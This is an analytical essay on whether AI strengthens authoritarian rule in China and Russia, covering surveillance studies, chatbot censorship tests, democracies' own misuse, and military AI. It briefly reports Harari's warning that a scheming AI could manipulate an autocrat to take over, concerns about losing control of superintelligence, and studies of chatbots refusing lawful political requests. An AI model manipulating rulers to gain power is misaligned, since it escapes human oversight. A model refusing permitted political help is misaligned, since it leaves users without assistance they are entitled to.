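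Harari's claim about data is weaker than his claim about work. His own example of AI's power is AlphaZero, a Google program that learned chess in four hours by playing against itself, without studying any human games. A government can't learn to run a country that way, so a huge database might still help it. But developers train language models largely on public text, which a democracy can collect as easily as a dictatorship.

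He has also changed his mind about whether AI will obey. In 2018 he thought AI was dangerous because it would "probably always obey its human masters". In the Spotmedia interview, about his later book *Nexus*, he warns that an autocrat who gives AI too much power could become its puppet. A scheming system would have to get past legislators, judges, state governors and the press to take over a democracy, but in a dictatorship it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". This argument resembles one Elon Musk says he made to Chinese officials, and it gives a selfish ruler a reason to limit the tools that Amodei expects him to build.

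The third version of the argument does not require a dictator or anyone with a plan. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them for taxes, work and military service. Autocracies have invested in schools for this reason, and the paper credits such investment with helping South Korea and Taiwan become democracies after two generations. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services.

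AI could weaken each of these ties. If most tax revenue came from AI systems, a government would have less reason to keep its people skilled and productive. If machines did the work of the police and army, it would no longer have to worry about officers refusing orders, or about angering the groups it recruits them from. The paper compares such governments to "rentier states", which get their money from sources such as oil. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army without taxing the public, and people who pay no taxes take less part in politics.

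*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a "token tax" on AI, uses the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about the two Gulf states, and it obscures the possibility that a ruler who doesn't depend on his people will still pay them well. They would have little power to make him continue, however, so the paper argues that governments should pass the tax early, while they still have an incentive to look after citizens.

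### A small model

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how the premises work together. A ruler puts a share *s* of his country's AI effort into political control and the rest into useful things such as factories and hospitals. His payoff is his chance of staying in power multiplied by the revenue he would then have.

Suppose a ruler spends a share *s* of his resources on political control. His chance of survival is 0.6 + 0.3*s*, his revenue is 1.5 − 0.5*s*, and his payoff is the product of the two, 0.9 + 0.15*s* − 0.15*s*². If he spends nothing on control, he has a 60% chance of survival and revenue of 1.5, for a payoff of 0.9. If he spends everything on it, his chance of survival rises to 90% but his revenue falls to 1.0, so his payoff is still 0.9. His payoff is highest, at about 0.94, when he spends half.

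| Case (all numbers invented) | Chance of survival | Revenue | Best *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian ruler | 0.6 + 0.3*s* | 1.5 − 0.5*s* | 0.5 |
| Leader facing elections and courts | 0.6 + 0.05*s* | 1.5 − 0.5*s* | 0 |
| Authoritarian ruler, automated economy | 0.6 + 0.3*s* | 1.5 − 0.1*s* | 1 |
| Leader facing elections and courts, automated economy | 0.6 + 0.05*s* | 1.5 − 0.1*s* | 1, but only just |

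In the first case, the ruler still puts half of his AI effort into useful things. Widespread AI clinics and AI tractors are therefore weak evidence against the argument, because a ruler who cared only about power and money would also build them.

The leader in the second case wants the same things but chooses no political control. Judges can block his surveillance and voters can punish him for it, so surveillance does little to keep him in power and still costs him revenue. The two leaders choose differently only because their institutions differ, so someone who thinks well of Xi's character could accept this explanation.

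Automation then removes most of the cost of repression, because the authoritarian ruler no longer loses much revenue when frightened people work badly or leave the country. He therefore raises repression to the maximum of 1. An elected leader in an automated economy would do the same, which fits the warning from Kulveit and colleagues that democracies are also at risk. But this raises the elected leader's payoff only from 0.90 to 0.91, so even a small legal penalty would stop him.

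The model makes the simplifying assumptions that citizens never adapt to surveillance, officials never betray the ruler, and the AI always obeys. It also assumes that the ruler knows every quantity in the model and cares only about power and revenue, though real leaders may also want their people to prosper. It treats effects as linear, though the first thousand cameras would probably help the ruler more than the last thousand. It also treats political control and useful work as separate projects, but the same language model can translate a medical textbook and search private messages.

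### The ruler who cannot see

In the model, the ruler knows how his people feel about him, but a real ruler may not. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI could leave autocrats with a worse understanding of their countries. A democratic government learns from votes, protests and newspapers when a policy is failing. An autocrat who has suppressed these may use an algorithm to find out what people think, but its training data will come from his own officials. If the police train a system on past arrests, it will point them towards groups they already suspect. They will then arrest more people from those groups, which will seem to prove the system right.

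Their best Chinese example is Xi's campaign against rural poverty, which he presented as a triumph of big data and AI. Some officials improved their statistics by pushing villagers out of their homes and into city apartments, where they fell back into poverty. Xi later acknowledged flaws in the campaign and questioned the use of uniform numerical targets. The episode shows how data can mislead a ruler, but also that he can eventually find out.

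Anastasopoulos and Lian give a statistical version of the objection. Suppose a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police will waste time and make new enemies if they go after everyone on the list, but they will miss real opponents if they make the system less sensitive.

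The authors claim that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, which is too strong. More computing power could produce a more accurate system. If it wrongly flagged only one person in a million, the police would have a list of about eleven people, ten of them real threats. Even with the less accurate system, the police could watch the 10,000 more closely instead of arresting them. The authors argue more convincingly that people adapt. Opponents invent code words and leave their phones at home, so a system trained on last year's behaviour looks for the wrong signs. Local officials also adjust the figures to please their superiors.

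They concede that AI is good at recognising people the police already know and at filtering predictable content. Fear also helps the ruler, because people who believe that everything they do is monitored will censor themselves even if the system misses most of it.

Their account of Iran supports Amodei's argument more than their own. Street cameras did not stop women from defying the hijab law or prevent enormous protests in January 2026. The regime survived through violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people, and for that it needed men willing to shoot, including foreign militias. Amodei fears that a future ruler will not need such men.

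We can add the information problem to the model by changing the ruler's chance of survival to 0.6 + 0.3*s* − 0.3*s*². Political control now raises it up to a point, after which the loss of information lowers it. Even in the automated economy, his best level of control falls from 1 to about 0.42. But if he doesn't realise that he is losing information, he will still choose 1, and his payoff will be 0.84, less than the 0.9 he would have had with no political control. Bad information may therefore ruin him without protecting his citizens. Farrell and colleagues also expect harm rather than restraint, writing in their subtitle that AI "makes dictators more dangerous".

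### The need for capable citizens

Economic growth gives a ruler another reason to hold back from empowering individuals. A government that wants advanced chips needs engineers who read foreign research and tell their managers when a design is wrong, and those engineers may question the government too. South Korea and Taiwan suggest that a ruler who educates his people for the sake of growth can end up with citizens who demand a say in government.

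In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, Truex describes the optimistic view that tools such as ChatGPT and Claude could undermine dictatorships because they are hard to censor. A chatbot can answer the same forbidden question in thousands of different ways, so a censor can't simply list what to ban, as with books.

One reply is that a ruler can often let people learn useful skills while restricting political ones. A student can use a chatbot to learn accounting even if it refuses to discuss a protest. A more serious reply is that automation may eventually make the student's skills unnecessary to the state.

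For now, though, the claim that rulers will stop needing people is the weakest of the four premises. Putin wants AI partly because Russia is short of workers, and China's five-year plan expects AI to create jobs. Scarce workers have some bargaining power, although scarcity also gives the government a reason to automate their jobs. The speed of automation could decide which effect matters more. Over fifty years, education would have time to change a society as it did in South Korea, but if automation takes only five, a ruler could stop needing his people before they gain any new rights.

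### Elected governments and companies

Harari's main example of mass surveillance in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* comes from a country with elections, Israel, which monitors Palestinians in the occupied West Bank. In October 2017 Israeli forces arrested a Palestinian labourer after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "hurt them", and released him when they realised the mistake. These Palestinians can't vote out the government that watches them, so the case shows that a democracy may treat people outside its electorate much as an autocracy treats its own citizens.

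Amodei also worries about his own side, ranking democracies with strong AI second among the actors he fears and AI companies fourth. He thinks the US government could probably record every public conversation without violating the constitution. Sorting through the recordings would once have been impractical, but AI could use them to work out the loyalties of most citizens. He also warns that companies like his could "brainwash their massive consumer user base".

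These examples weaken the claim that only authoritarian governments will misuse AI, but they do not make those governments less likely to misuse it. In a democracy, a newspaper can expose a secret programme, a court can halt it and voters can replace the people who ordered it. Those safeguards can fail, and Amodei says they are already eroding in some democracies. The safeguards may also become less useful if, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, politicians are still elected but rely on AI systems to draft laws that few people understand.

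### Beijing's answer

The Chinese government would deny that it must choose between political control and individual empowerment. Its 1991 white paper on human rights called subsistence the foremost right, and officials have long argued that development and public order are what give people real choices. A villager with no doctor nearby has few good options, even if he can freely criticise the health minister. China's plans for AI in local clinics fit this view, as does Xi's offer in Shanghai to help poorer countries.

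Much of this is true. Learning and earning are part of individual empowerment, and people who are ill or afraid of being robbed will find it harder to use political rights. A poor country that used AI to double its number of competent doctors would help its people a great deal.

But the answer assumes that the officials who keep order are not themselves the threat. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that during a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, local officials apparently stopped depositors from travelling to protest over their savings by turning their COVID health codes red. Beijing could reasonably call this an abuse by local officials, but the officials they wanted to protest against could still decide whether the depositors could travel.

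### From the argument to chip restrictions

Amodei uses the argument to support several policies. He wants the United States not to sell chips, chipmaking equipment or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party, and compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He thinks China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that powerful AI will very likely arrive within those years. He wants a coalition of democracies to use AI to defend itself and, if it gets far enough ahead, to contain autocracies. He also wants to ban mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and to treat some of the worst uses of powerful AI as crimes against humanity.

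In a document on AI leadership in 2028, his company, Anthropic, repeats the point about human enforcers and argues that elected governments should shape the rules for AI. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate on the company's behalf that the Chinese Communist Party seeks "run-the-table dominance" in the most critical technologies. He added that Anthropic had stopped serving companies whose majority owners are in restricted regions such as China, wherever the companies themselves are based.

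The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that some critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, and others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. The company would gain from weaker Chinese competitors, though refusing customers also costs it money. Its opponents have interests too. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* contrasts Anthropic's support for stronger export controls with the position of Nvidia, which sells the chips.

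The four premises concern what a ruler does to his own people, so supporters of chip restrictions need several further claims to justify the policy.

Supporters of a ban on chip sales to China have to show that repression needs those chips. Cameras and keyword filters can run on ordinary hardware, so a ban would mainly delay the more advanced tools that Amodei describes. The ban must also slow China more than it encourages domestic chipmaking. Beijing would probably try to make its own chips even if American sales continued.

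Americans also need a reason to think that a repressive government would use AI against other countries. Current Affairs objects that authoritarianism is internal to a country and does not make it a threat to others. Amodei replies, in effect, that the risk is too large to take, because a country with powerful AI could outsmart every other country and might keep extending its lead by using each generation of AI to design the next. That explains why such a country would be dangerous if it were hostile, but not whether China would be hostile. Chhabra's claim about technological dominance answers only part of that question.

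People under authoritarian governments might not benefit from a democratic lead. Amodei admits that even if several powers balanced one another, each could repress its own population. Foreign pressure could make repression worse. In the original model, if outside threats reduce the ruler's basic chance of survival from 0.6 to 0.4, his best share of political control rises from 0.5 to about 0.83. Amodei wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and a ruler who learned of such operations would have a new reason to watch everyone more closely.

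Finally, the leading democracy must be able to keep its own AI under human control. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark calls the democratic coalition strategy fundamentally flawed whatever one's geopolitical preferences. If nobody knows how to restrain a superintelligence, it matters little which country builds it first. Amodei has tried to reduce this danger by proposing, in June 2026, that governments should be able to block powerful models when independent testers find an unacceptable risk, including a risk of loss of control (Ryan 2026, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*). But a government that believes it must stay ahead of China will find it hard to block its country's best model.

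## What AI deployment in China and Russia shows

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is probably the most careful measurement so far of AI as a tool of political control. It found that Chinese police buy more facial-recognition software after local protests, and that the software seems to make later protests less likely. These findings support the argument that authoritarian rulers will use AI to stay in power. Beraja, Kao and colleagues also found that companies with police contracts went on to write more software for shops and other ordinary customers, so in this case political control did not hold back useful technology.

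### From protests to police purchases

The four economists started with 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database that extracts events from news reports. They also used almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 in the finance ministry's archive, including 28,023 between security agencies and makers of facial-recognition software. In one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

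The study compared each prefecture, an administrative area below a province, with itself over time. When unrest rose by about 18 episodes, police purchases rose by roughly 0.7 contracts in the next quarter. These are increases of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a number usually varies) in unrest and about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

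Unrest and purchases might still rise together for some other reason, for instance because a booming city has more disputes and a richer police force. The economists used the weather to address this. A thunderstorm may keep people at home, so when protests are breaking out around the country, storms affect which cities have protests. Storms probably have little other effect on what the police buy in the next quarter. The economists used a statistical procedure to search 18 weather measurements for the combinations that best predicted unrest. When they counted only the unrest that these combinations predicted, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

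### Whether the software prevents protests

Showing that the software works is harder. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so the cities with the most software might also have the most protests, even if the software reduces them. The economists therefore looked at what happened when the weather favoured protests. In places where the police had one standard deviation more software, such weather raised unrest by about a quarter less. Where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, it raised unrest by less than half as much. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, presumably because without the software people have to go through the footage themselves.

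AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies did not have this effect, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects modern, well-run cities having fewer protests. But the police did not buy their software at random, and a city that bought a lot of it may also have recruited more informants. The estimates for software without cameras are only just statistically significant. If the police got better at hiding protests from journalists, protests would also seem to have fallen, though according to the paper, Chinese censors have generally tolerated news of local unrest.

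Dario Amodei fears that AI will free rulers from their dependence on human enforcers. One of the smaller results shows a change in that direction. A year after buying the software, police departments hired fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks. The departments still needed people to make arrests.

### What the companies did next

Companies that won their first police contract after a period of high unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of almost half. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. These companies were also more likely to start exporting, though the dataset contains only 176 export deals.

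Police contracts give facial recognition companies money and access to huge collections of images, and a program that can pick a face out of a crowd can also recognise a returning customer. In the previous section's simple model of a ruler's choices, effort spent on political control reduced revenue. With facial recognition, that effort may reduce revenue only slightly or even increase it, which would give a ruler less reason to limit political control than in the model.

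This result does not necessarily extend to the whole economy. When Beraja and colleagues compared these companies with others that had won non-police contracts in similarly tense places, the estimated advantage ranged from about four to ten products, and one of the lower estimates was not statistically different from zero. They also could not tell whether the contracts drew engineers away from other fields, such as medical AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that censorship and surveillance can hinder research as well as supply it with data. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI, and their unrest data end in 2020, before chatbots became widespread.

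The same four economists later studied the international trade in surveillance AI and found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import it from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. Imports from the United States showed no such pattern. This suggests that some foreign governments buy the technology for the same reason Chinese police do, but it doesn't suggest that Beijing urges them to.

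### Censors, courts and minority languages

Newer AI systems can process language, not just faces. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) examined how the Chinese state and Chinese companies used these systems between 2023 and 2025. The researchers tested models and read procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements. They work at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that advises Australia's government. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the study.

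They conclude that AI now does much of China's online censorship, scanning posts and deleting banned ones within seconds. But their review of more than 100 job advertisements for censors showed that companies still need people with political and cultural judgment that the software lacks. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship systems to smaller companies, so the legal duty to censor has created a market that makes compliance cheaper.

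Police and prisons also use AI, and Beijing is encouraging courts to use it to recommend judgments and sentences as well as to draft routine paperwork. Ryan and colleagues worry that this will make it harder for defence lawyers to appeal. If nobody can explain why a program recommended eight years instead of five, a lawyer has much less to challenge than when a judge gives reasons.

The balance between AI's benefits and its use for surveillance looks much worse for China's ethnic minorities than for other citizens. Commercial models such as DeepSeek's are not good enough in languages like Uyghur and Tibetan to monitor conversations, and there are too few paying customers to justify better ones. The state is therefore supporting models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, with the stated purpose of monitoring communication in text, audio and video. It also wants to use them on speakers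 of those languages abroad. The same technology could explain a prescription to a Tibetan herder, but officials are not funding it for that purpose.

Procurement documents show what officials want, but the product they receive may be much worse. A police force can order software that detects discontent and receive software that often mistakes jokes for complaints. The study also focuses on areas where things were changing quickly or where the risk to human rights was growing, and by its own account these do not represent all Chinese uses of AI. It is therefore good evidence that the state is extending political control through AI, but it can't show what share of China's AI effort goes toward this.

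### Political questions for chatbots

A Chinese model may fail to answer a question about the Tiananmen massacre because the company that built it made it withhold an answer it could otherwise give. It may also fail because censors had already removed the subject from the Chinese text it was trained on, in which case nobody at the company may have made any decision about Tiananmen.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, generally asking each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 3% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the American models tested for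 accuracy. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM had error rates of about 8%, within the range of the American models.

Researchers have tried several ways to tell deliberate refusal from the effects of skewed training text. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) compares a model's responses to the same questions in two languages. Lantern, a site that summarises research, describes a test of seven American models in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and Traditional Chinese, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

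| Test | Result | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in Chinese and in English (Pan and Xu) | The maker's country mattered much more than the language | Gaps in Chinese training text may also affect English answers |
| Ask 30 less sensitive questions (Pan and Xu) | The gap between Chinese and American models shrank | The authors checked that a Chinese search engine covered these topics, so the training text probably did too |
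| Compare a model from before the August 2023 rules (Pan and Xu) | That model, ChatGLM, refused least of the Chinese models | It is a single model, with academic origins |
| See whether a model that refuses in Chinese has the facts in English (*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*) | GLM-Z1 answered all 32 questions in English, then refused several topics in Chinese | It is one clear case, and other models behaved differently |
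| Ask American models in both scripts (Lantern) | Answers in Simplified Chinese were more neutral and closer to censored text | Readers of the two scripts also write differently about politics |

The GLM-Z1 result is the most persuasive evidence of deliberate refusal, because the model had clearly learned the facts. The American result suggests that the training text is skewed, since American companies have no obvious reason to sanitise answers in one Chinese script and not the other. Both causes probably contribute. Deliberate choices by companies seem to explain most of the refusals, while the training text may explain why some answers are bland.

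Neither explanation shows that the models treat organising as more dangerous than complaining, which the theory of political control predicts. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. The same request might concern Beijing and Shanghai, Washington and Atlanta, or two invented towns, with only the place names and the word for the government changed. Some requests asked for help expressing an opinion and others for help mobilising people, either for or against the government.

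Chinese models refused the same request substantially more often when it concerned China. They were more likely to refuse requests that involved mobilising people, even for a peaceful campaign supporting the government, and this mattered more than whether the request opposed the government. This is close to what the theory predicts about the farmer who wants to contact his neighbours. But the models also refused some harmless criticism, even though they could tell criticism from organising when the researchers asked them to classify requests. A company has good reason to refuse both if it can be punished for saying too much but not for saying too little.

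The same researchers found weaker evidence that Chinese models are especially strict about politics in general. They compared four Chinese and four American models on 58 pairs of harmful requests, half of them political. The gap between the two groups was 18 percentage points larger for political requests. But of the 70 ways to label four of the eight models "Chinese", about a quarter would have produced a difference at least that large. The difference also disappeared without two of the American models. We should therefore be careful with country rankings based on a handful of models.

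### Cameras, conscripts and books in Russia

No study measures cause and effect in Russia as *AI-tocracy* does for China, so the evidence is mainly individual cases. Nikolay Glukhin, whom the Moscow metro's cameras identified after his one-man protest, was one of many protesters identified this way. In 2023, Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and concluded that facial recognition had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the police also began using facial recognition to detain people before they could protest.

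In April 2023 Moscow's military commissar told TASS that the city would also use video surveillance to find out where conscripts were living. Officials can use the same network to find a thief, a protester or a man avoiding the draft, depending on whose photograph they add to the list. A city may therefore build such a network to fight crime, with public support, and later use it for political control at little extra cost.

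Russia's weakness in language models has not held back its use of facial recognition much. In an American government ranking that Beraja and colleagues cite, Chinese companies had the four most accurate facial-recognition algorithms, and a Russian company made the top ten. Moscow was already using cameras to identify protesters before sanctions cut off Russia's access to the most advanced chips.

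Russia also uses AI to search for banned material. In February 2023 its internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, launched Oculus, a system that scans images and videos for banned content, including calls to join unauthorised protests. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* reports that since 2025 the authorities have used AI to check books for "drug propaganda" and political disloyalty, and that publishers have withdrawn many titles and censored themselves more. The centre is a Ukrainian organisation with a stake in how the world sees Russia, and it doesn't say how many withdrawals resulted from an AI search. But it is plausible that AI searches led to withdrawals, because software can check a publisher's whole catalogue for forbidden subjects far faster than officials can read it.

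Russian chatbots are evasive too. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refused to answer questions in Russian about political figures. Some of these refusals were innocent, because the paper also counted a model saying it had never heard of a politician as a refusal. Ukraine Crisis Media Center says both models change the subject when asked about Crimea or the killings in Bucha. It adds that former president Dmitry Medvedev and others have attacked Russian models as too liberal and unpatriotic. If their complaints are sincere, the developers have been avoiding trouble more than spreading the official line, and the new check on "traditional values" may push them towards producing propaganda instead of avoiding questions.

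### What people gain

By June 2025, 515 million people in China had used generative AI, according to the country's official internet statistics. Most people do not ask chatbots for help with political activity such as organising a protest. For an accountant with a spreadsheet problem, or a student who can't follow a proof, a cheap Chinese model may be nearly as useful as an American one. Pan and Xu found that Chinese models refused far fewer of the 30 less sensitive questions, though political caution can also affect requests that seem harmless. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao.

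Some of the best-measured benefits of AI are in medicine. In 2023 Cao and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on a Chinese system that looks for growths in the pancreas on ordinary CT scans, where radiologists easily miss them. In a test on 20,530 patients, it found 93% of the growths and cleared 99.9% of the patients who had none. False alarms are still a problem, but they do less harm than those from software that looks for dissidents, because they lead to another scan rather than a police visit. The test did not measure how many lives the system saves, which depends on whether patients can get treatment. Moscow has used AI to help read millions of medical scans since 2020.

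The evidence on education is thinner. Since autumn 2025, Beijing has required its schools to teach at least eight hours of AI lessons a year. This gives children access to the subject, but the required hours are not evidence of what they learn.

Open-weight models offer individuals the most freedom. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects that Beijing censors. A Chinese programmer can download such a model and run it at home, outside China's main rules on generative AI. But the programmer would need the skill, a powerful computer and a way past the state's internet filters. Liu and colleagues also found that open-weight models were more restrictive on requests about China, so some restrictions are probably built into the weights. Few people will retrain a model to remove them, and most will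 use whatever app is available on their phone.

The Chinese government also protects people from companies that use AI. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, let users switch off personalised recommendations and forbid unreasonable price discrimination. They also require delivery platforms to protect workers' pay and rest when algorithms assign the orders. Ryan and colleagues list the same rules among those that force companies to remove politically harmful content. Since June 2025, other rules have barred businesses from making a face scan the only way to prove one's identity. These protections help people such as couriers and hotel guests in their dealings with companies, but do little for someone with a complaint about the police.

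Surveys suggest that Chinese people are enthusiastic about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of respondents in China thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos questions people online, so its Chinese sample is richer and more urban than the population as a whole. Respondents may also hesitate to criticise something the government promotes.

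Political scientists use list experiments to estimate how much people hide their views. They give one group three harmless statements and a second group the same three plus a sensitive one, and ask only how many statements each person agrees with. If the averages are 1.5 and 2.1, about 60% of the second group agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell which individuals do. Carter, Carter and Schick used this method in China and found that support for the leadership fell from over 90% in direct questions to between 50% and 70%. Opinions about AI are less dangerous to express, so the drop would probably be smaller. Even a large drop might leave Chinese respondents more positive about AI than Americans, many of whom say openly that they distrust it.

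### What democracies do as well

Police in democracies also use facial recognition and make mistakes with it. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he did not commit, after software wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to a shoplifter. Williams sued, and in 2024 the city agreed not to arrest people based on a facial-recognition match alone. In Britain, the campaigner Ed Bridges took police to court for scanning faces in Cardiff, including at a protest. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the police had acted unlawfully, but British police have continued to use the technology under revised policies.

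Glukhin won his case too, but in a European court that Russia no longer recognised. The technology in these cases is similar, and so is the temptation to use it widely. But when people objected in democracies, courts made the police change how they used facial recognition, though they did not end its use.

Western chatbots also refuse political requests. Fortune (2026) reports on a test by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The board, testing from Australia, gave identical political prompts about ten countries to ten commercial models, nearly all of them American. Some American models responded as though the speech laws of countries such as China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand applied to users elsewhere. OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), a machine-written summary in an incident database, reports that major American models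 often refuse to criticise Xi but readily criticise democratic leaders. No democratic law requires these refusals. The companies may be too cautious, or the models may be reproducing caution in their training data.

A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of authoritarian rule. China shows two stronger signs, a law that requires models to refuse political requests and refusals that become stricter when citizens want to organise at home. Americans who dislike a model's answers can also switch to a competitor, whereas China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023 and requires domestic competitors to follow the same content rules.

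Ryan and colleagues argue that AI in open societies does harm mostly through neglect, while in China the harm is deliberate. This is too generous to democracies, whose police and intelligence services also choose their targets deliberately, and too simple about China, where officials also use AI to read scans and catch thieves. The countries differ more clearly in their institutions than in their intentions. Institutions also affect what outsiders can see, because lawsuits and newspapers expose American failures, while many Chinese and Russian ones presumably never become public.

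### Who gains and who loses

In most areas of daily life, political control has grown alongside individual empowerment rather than replacing it. Chinese citizens can learn and earn more with AI than they could five years ago, and police spending on facial recognition seems to have helped commercial software. The growth of both is compatible with the argument about authoritarian rulers, as the simple model showed.

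Displacement is happening, but mainly in particular activities and groups. A Chinese user who wants help bringing people together will often get less from a domestic model than from a foreign one that the state blocks. A Russian who wants to protest, or to avoid fighting in Ukraine, was safer before cameras could recognise him. The Chinese state is paying for AI that can monitor conversations in Uyghur, a language that commercial models handle badly. Population averages hide these losses because a better chatbot for a hundred million office workers outweighs almost anything that happens to a few thousand activists.

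It is harder to say what people would have had without political control, but they would probably have had domestic models that answered more of their questions and, unless the American companies had kept them out, legal access to the best American models. The most important loss may be the campaigns that people never started because they expected to be watched, and no survey or refusal test can measure those.

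## Which limits Beijing and Moscow accept on weapons and advanced AI

Accepting limits on weapons or on the most capable models would require Beijing and Moscow to give something up, whereas using AI to watch their own citizens does not. Their willingness to accept such limits is therefore a better test of how seriously they take AI's dangers. China has publicly accepted that people must make the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it has agreed to talk with the United States about AI risks. Russia has no comparable arrangement, and it is already using AI in a war. Neither government has offered to slow the development of the most capable systems.

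### What China's officers want, and what they doubt

China's armed forces expect war to become "intelligentized" (*zhinenghua*), their word for fighting in which AI finds targets, steers unmanned vehicles and advises commanders. The 2019 defence white paper described this kind of war as on the horizon, and at the 2022 Party congress Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. The main attraction is speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, explains in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents.

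Chinese officers and defence researchers have also published doubts about military AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of CSET, reviews dozens of their Chinese-language journal articles. Many worried that the armed forces lacked good data, that sensors and networks would not survive an enemy's attacks, and that nobody could test the systems well enough to trust them. China has not fought a large war since 1979, so it has little combat experience to train models on.

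Liao fears that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on an AI system and approve whatever it suggests. Too little trust is also a problem, because a commander who rechecks every recommendation loses the speed that was the reason for buying the system.

These doubts give Beijing a practical reason to keep people in charge of weapons, whatever it thinks about loss of control. An unreliable system may not carry out a general's orders, and it can start an unwanted war by hitting the wrong ship. But a limit that is based on poor reliability will last only until the systems improve. The articles are also weak evidence of what the high command believes, since officers may publish complaints about data and testing partly to get funding for both.

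### Russia's drones and the radio link

Most attack drones in the war in Ukraine need a pilot, who steers using video sent over radio. Jammers cut that link, often just before the drone arrives. A drone with image-recognition software can lock on to the target and steer itself for the rest of the flight without the link. A Russian defence-industry source told TASS in August 2025 that all new models in the combat zone could do this "without operator participation", as Sokolov recounts. The source had a reason to boast, so "all" may be an exaggeration.

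The V2U reconnaissance drone does more by itself. Sokolov, a Ukrainian military analyst based in Kyiv, writes that it uses a small Nvidia computer to find its way over terrain without satellite navigation and to coordinate with other drones in a swarm. There is a large legal and moral difference between software that completes an attack on a target a pilot has chosen and software that chooses the target itself. Drones of either kind can look the same from outside, and wreckage can show which processor a drone carried but not necessarily whether a person or the software picked the target.

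Russia has two wartime reasons to hand more of a drone's flight to software: to get through jamming and to protect drone pilots. Rubicon, a drone unit set up under Defence Minister Andrei Belousov, finds Ukrainian drone pilots by combining intercepted radio signals with AI analysis, and Russian artillery then fires on them. Russian pilots face the same danger because their transmissions can also be traced. A drone that flies its last kilometre alone lets its pilot stop transmitting sooner. If Moscow accepted a rule that a person must be able to intervene until the moment of impact, it would lose more drones and probably more pilots.

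Russia's plans for military AI extend well beyond the battlefield in Ukraine. Its armaments programme for 2027–2036 includes AI for strategic nuclear forces and for unmanned systems such as Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo. Sokolov thinks this raises concern about experiments with AI in nuclear command. Such experiments are possible, but the programme could be referring to something less alarming, such as navigation. A torpedo on a long voyage has to navigate by itself because radio barely penetrates seawater, and a person could still decide whether to launch it.

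### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a convention on inhumane weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a treaty. Russia wants the discussion to stay in Geneva. It argues that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that each state should decide for itself how to keep its weapons under human control.

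In December 2023 the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. It asked the secretary-general to collect countries' views and prepare a report. Russia voted against it and China abstained. Russia also voted against similar resolutions in 2024 and 2025. In 2025 the United States voted with Russia, and China abstained. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty by 2026. In November 2026 he was still calling autonomous weapons politically unacceptable and asking for a ban, according to Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026).

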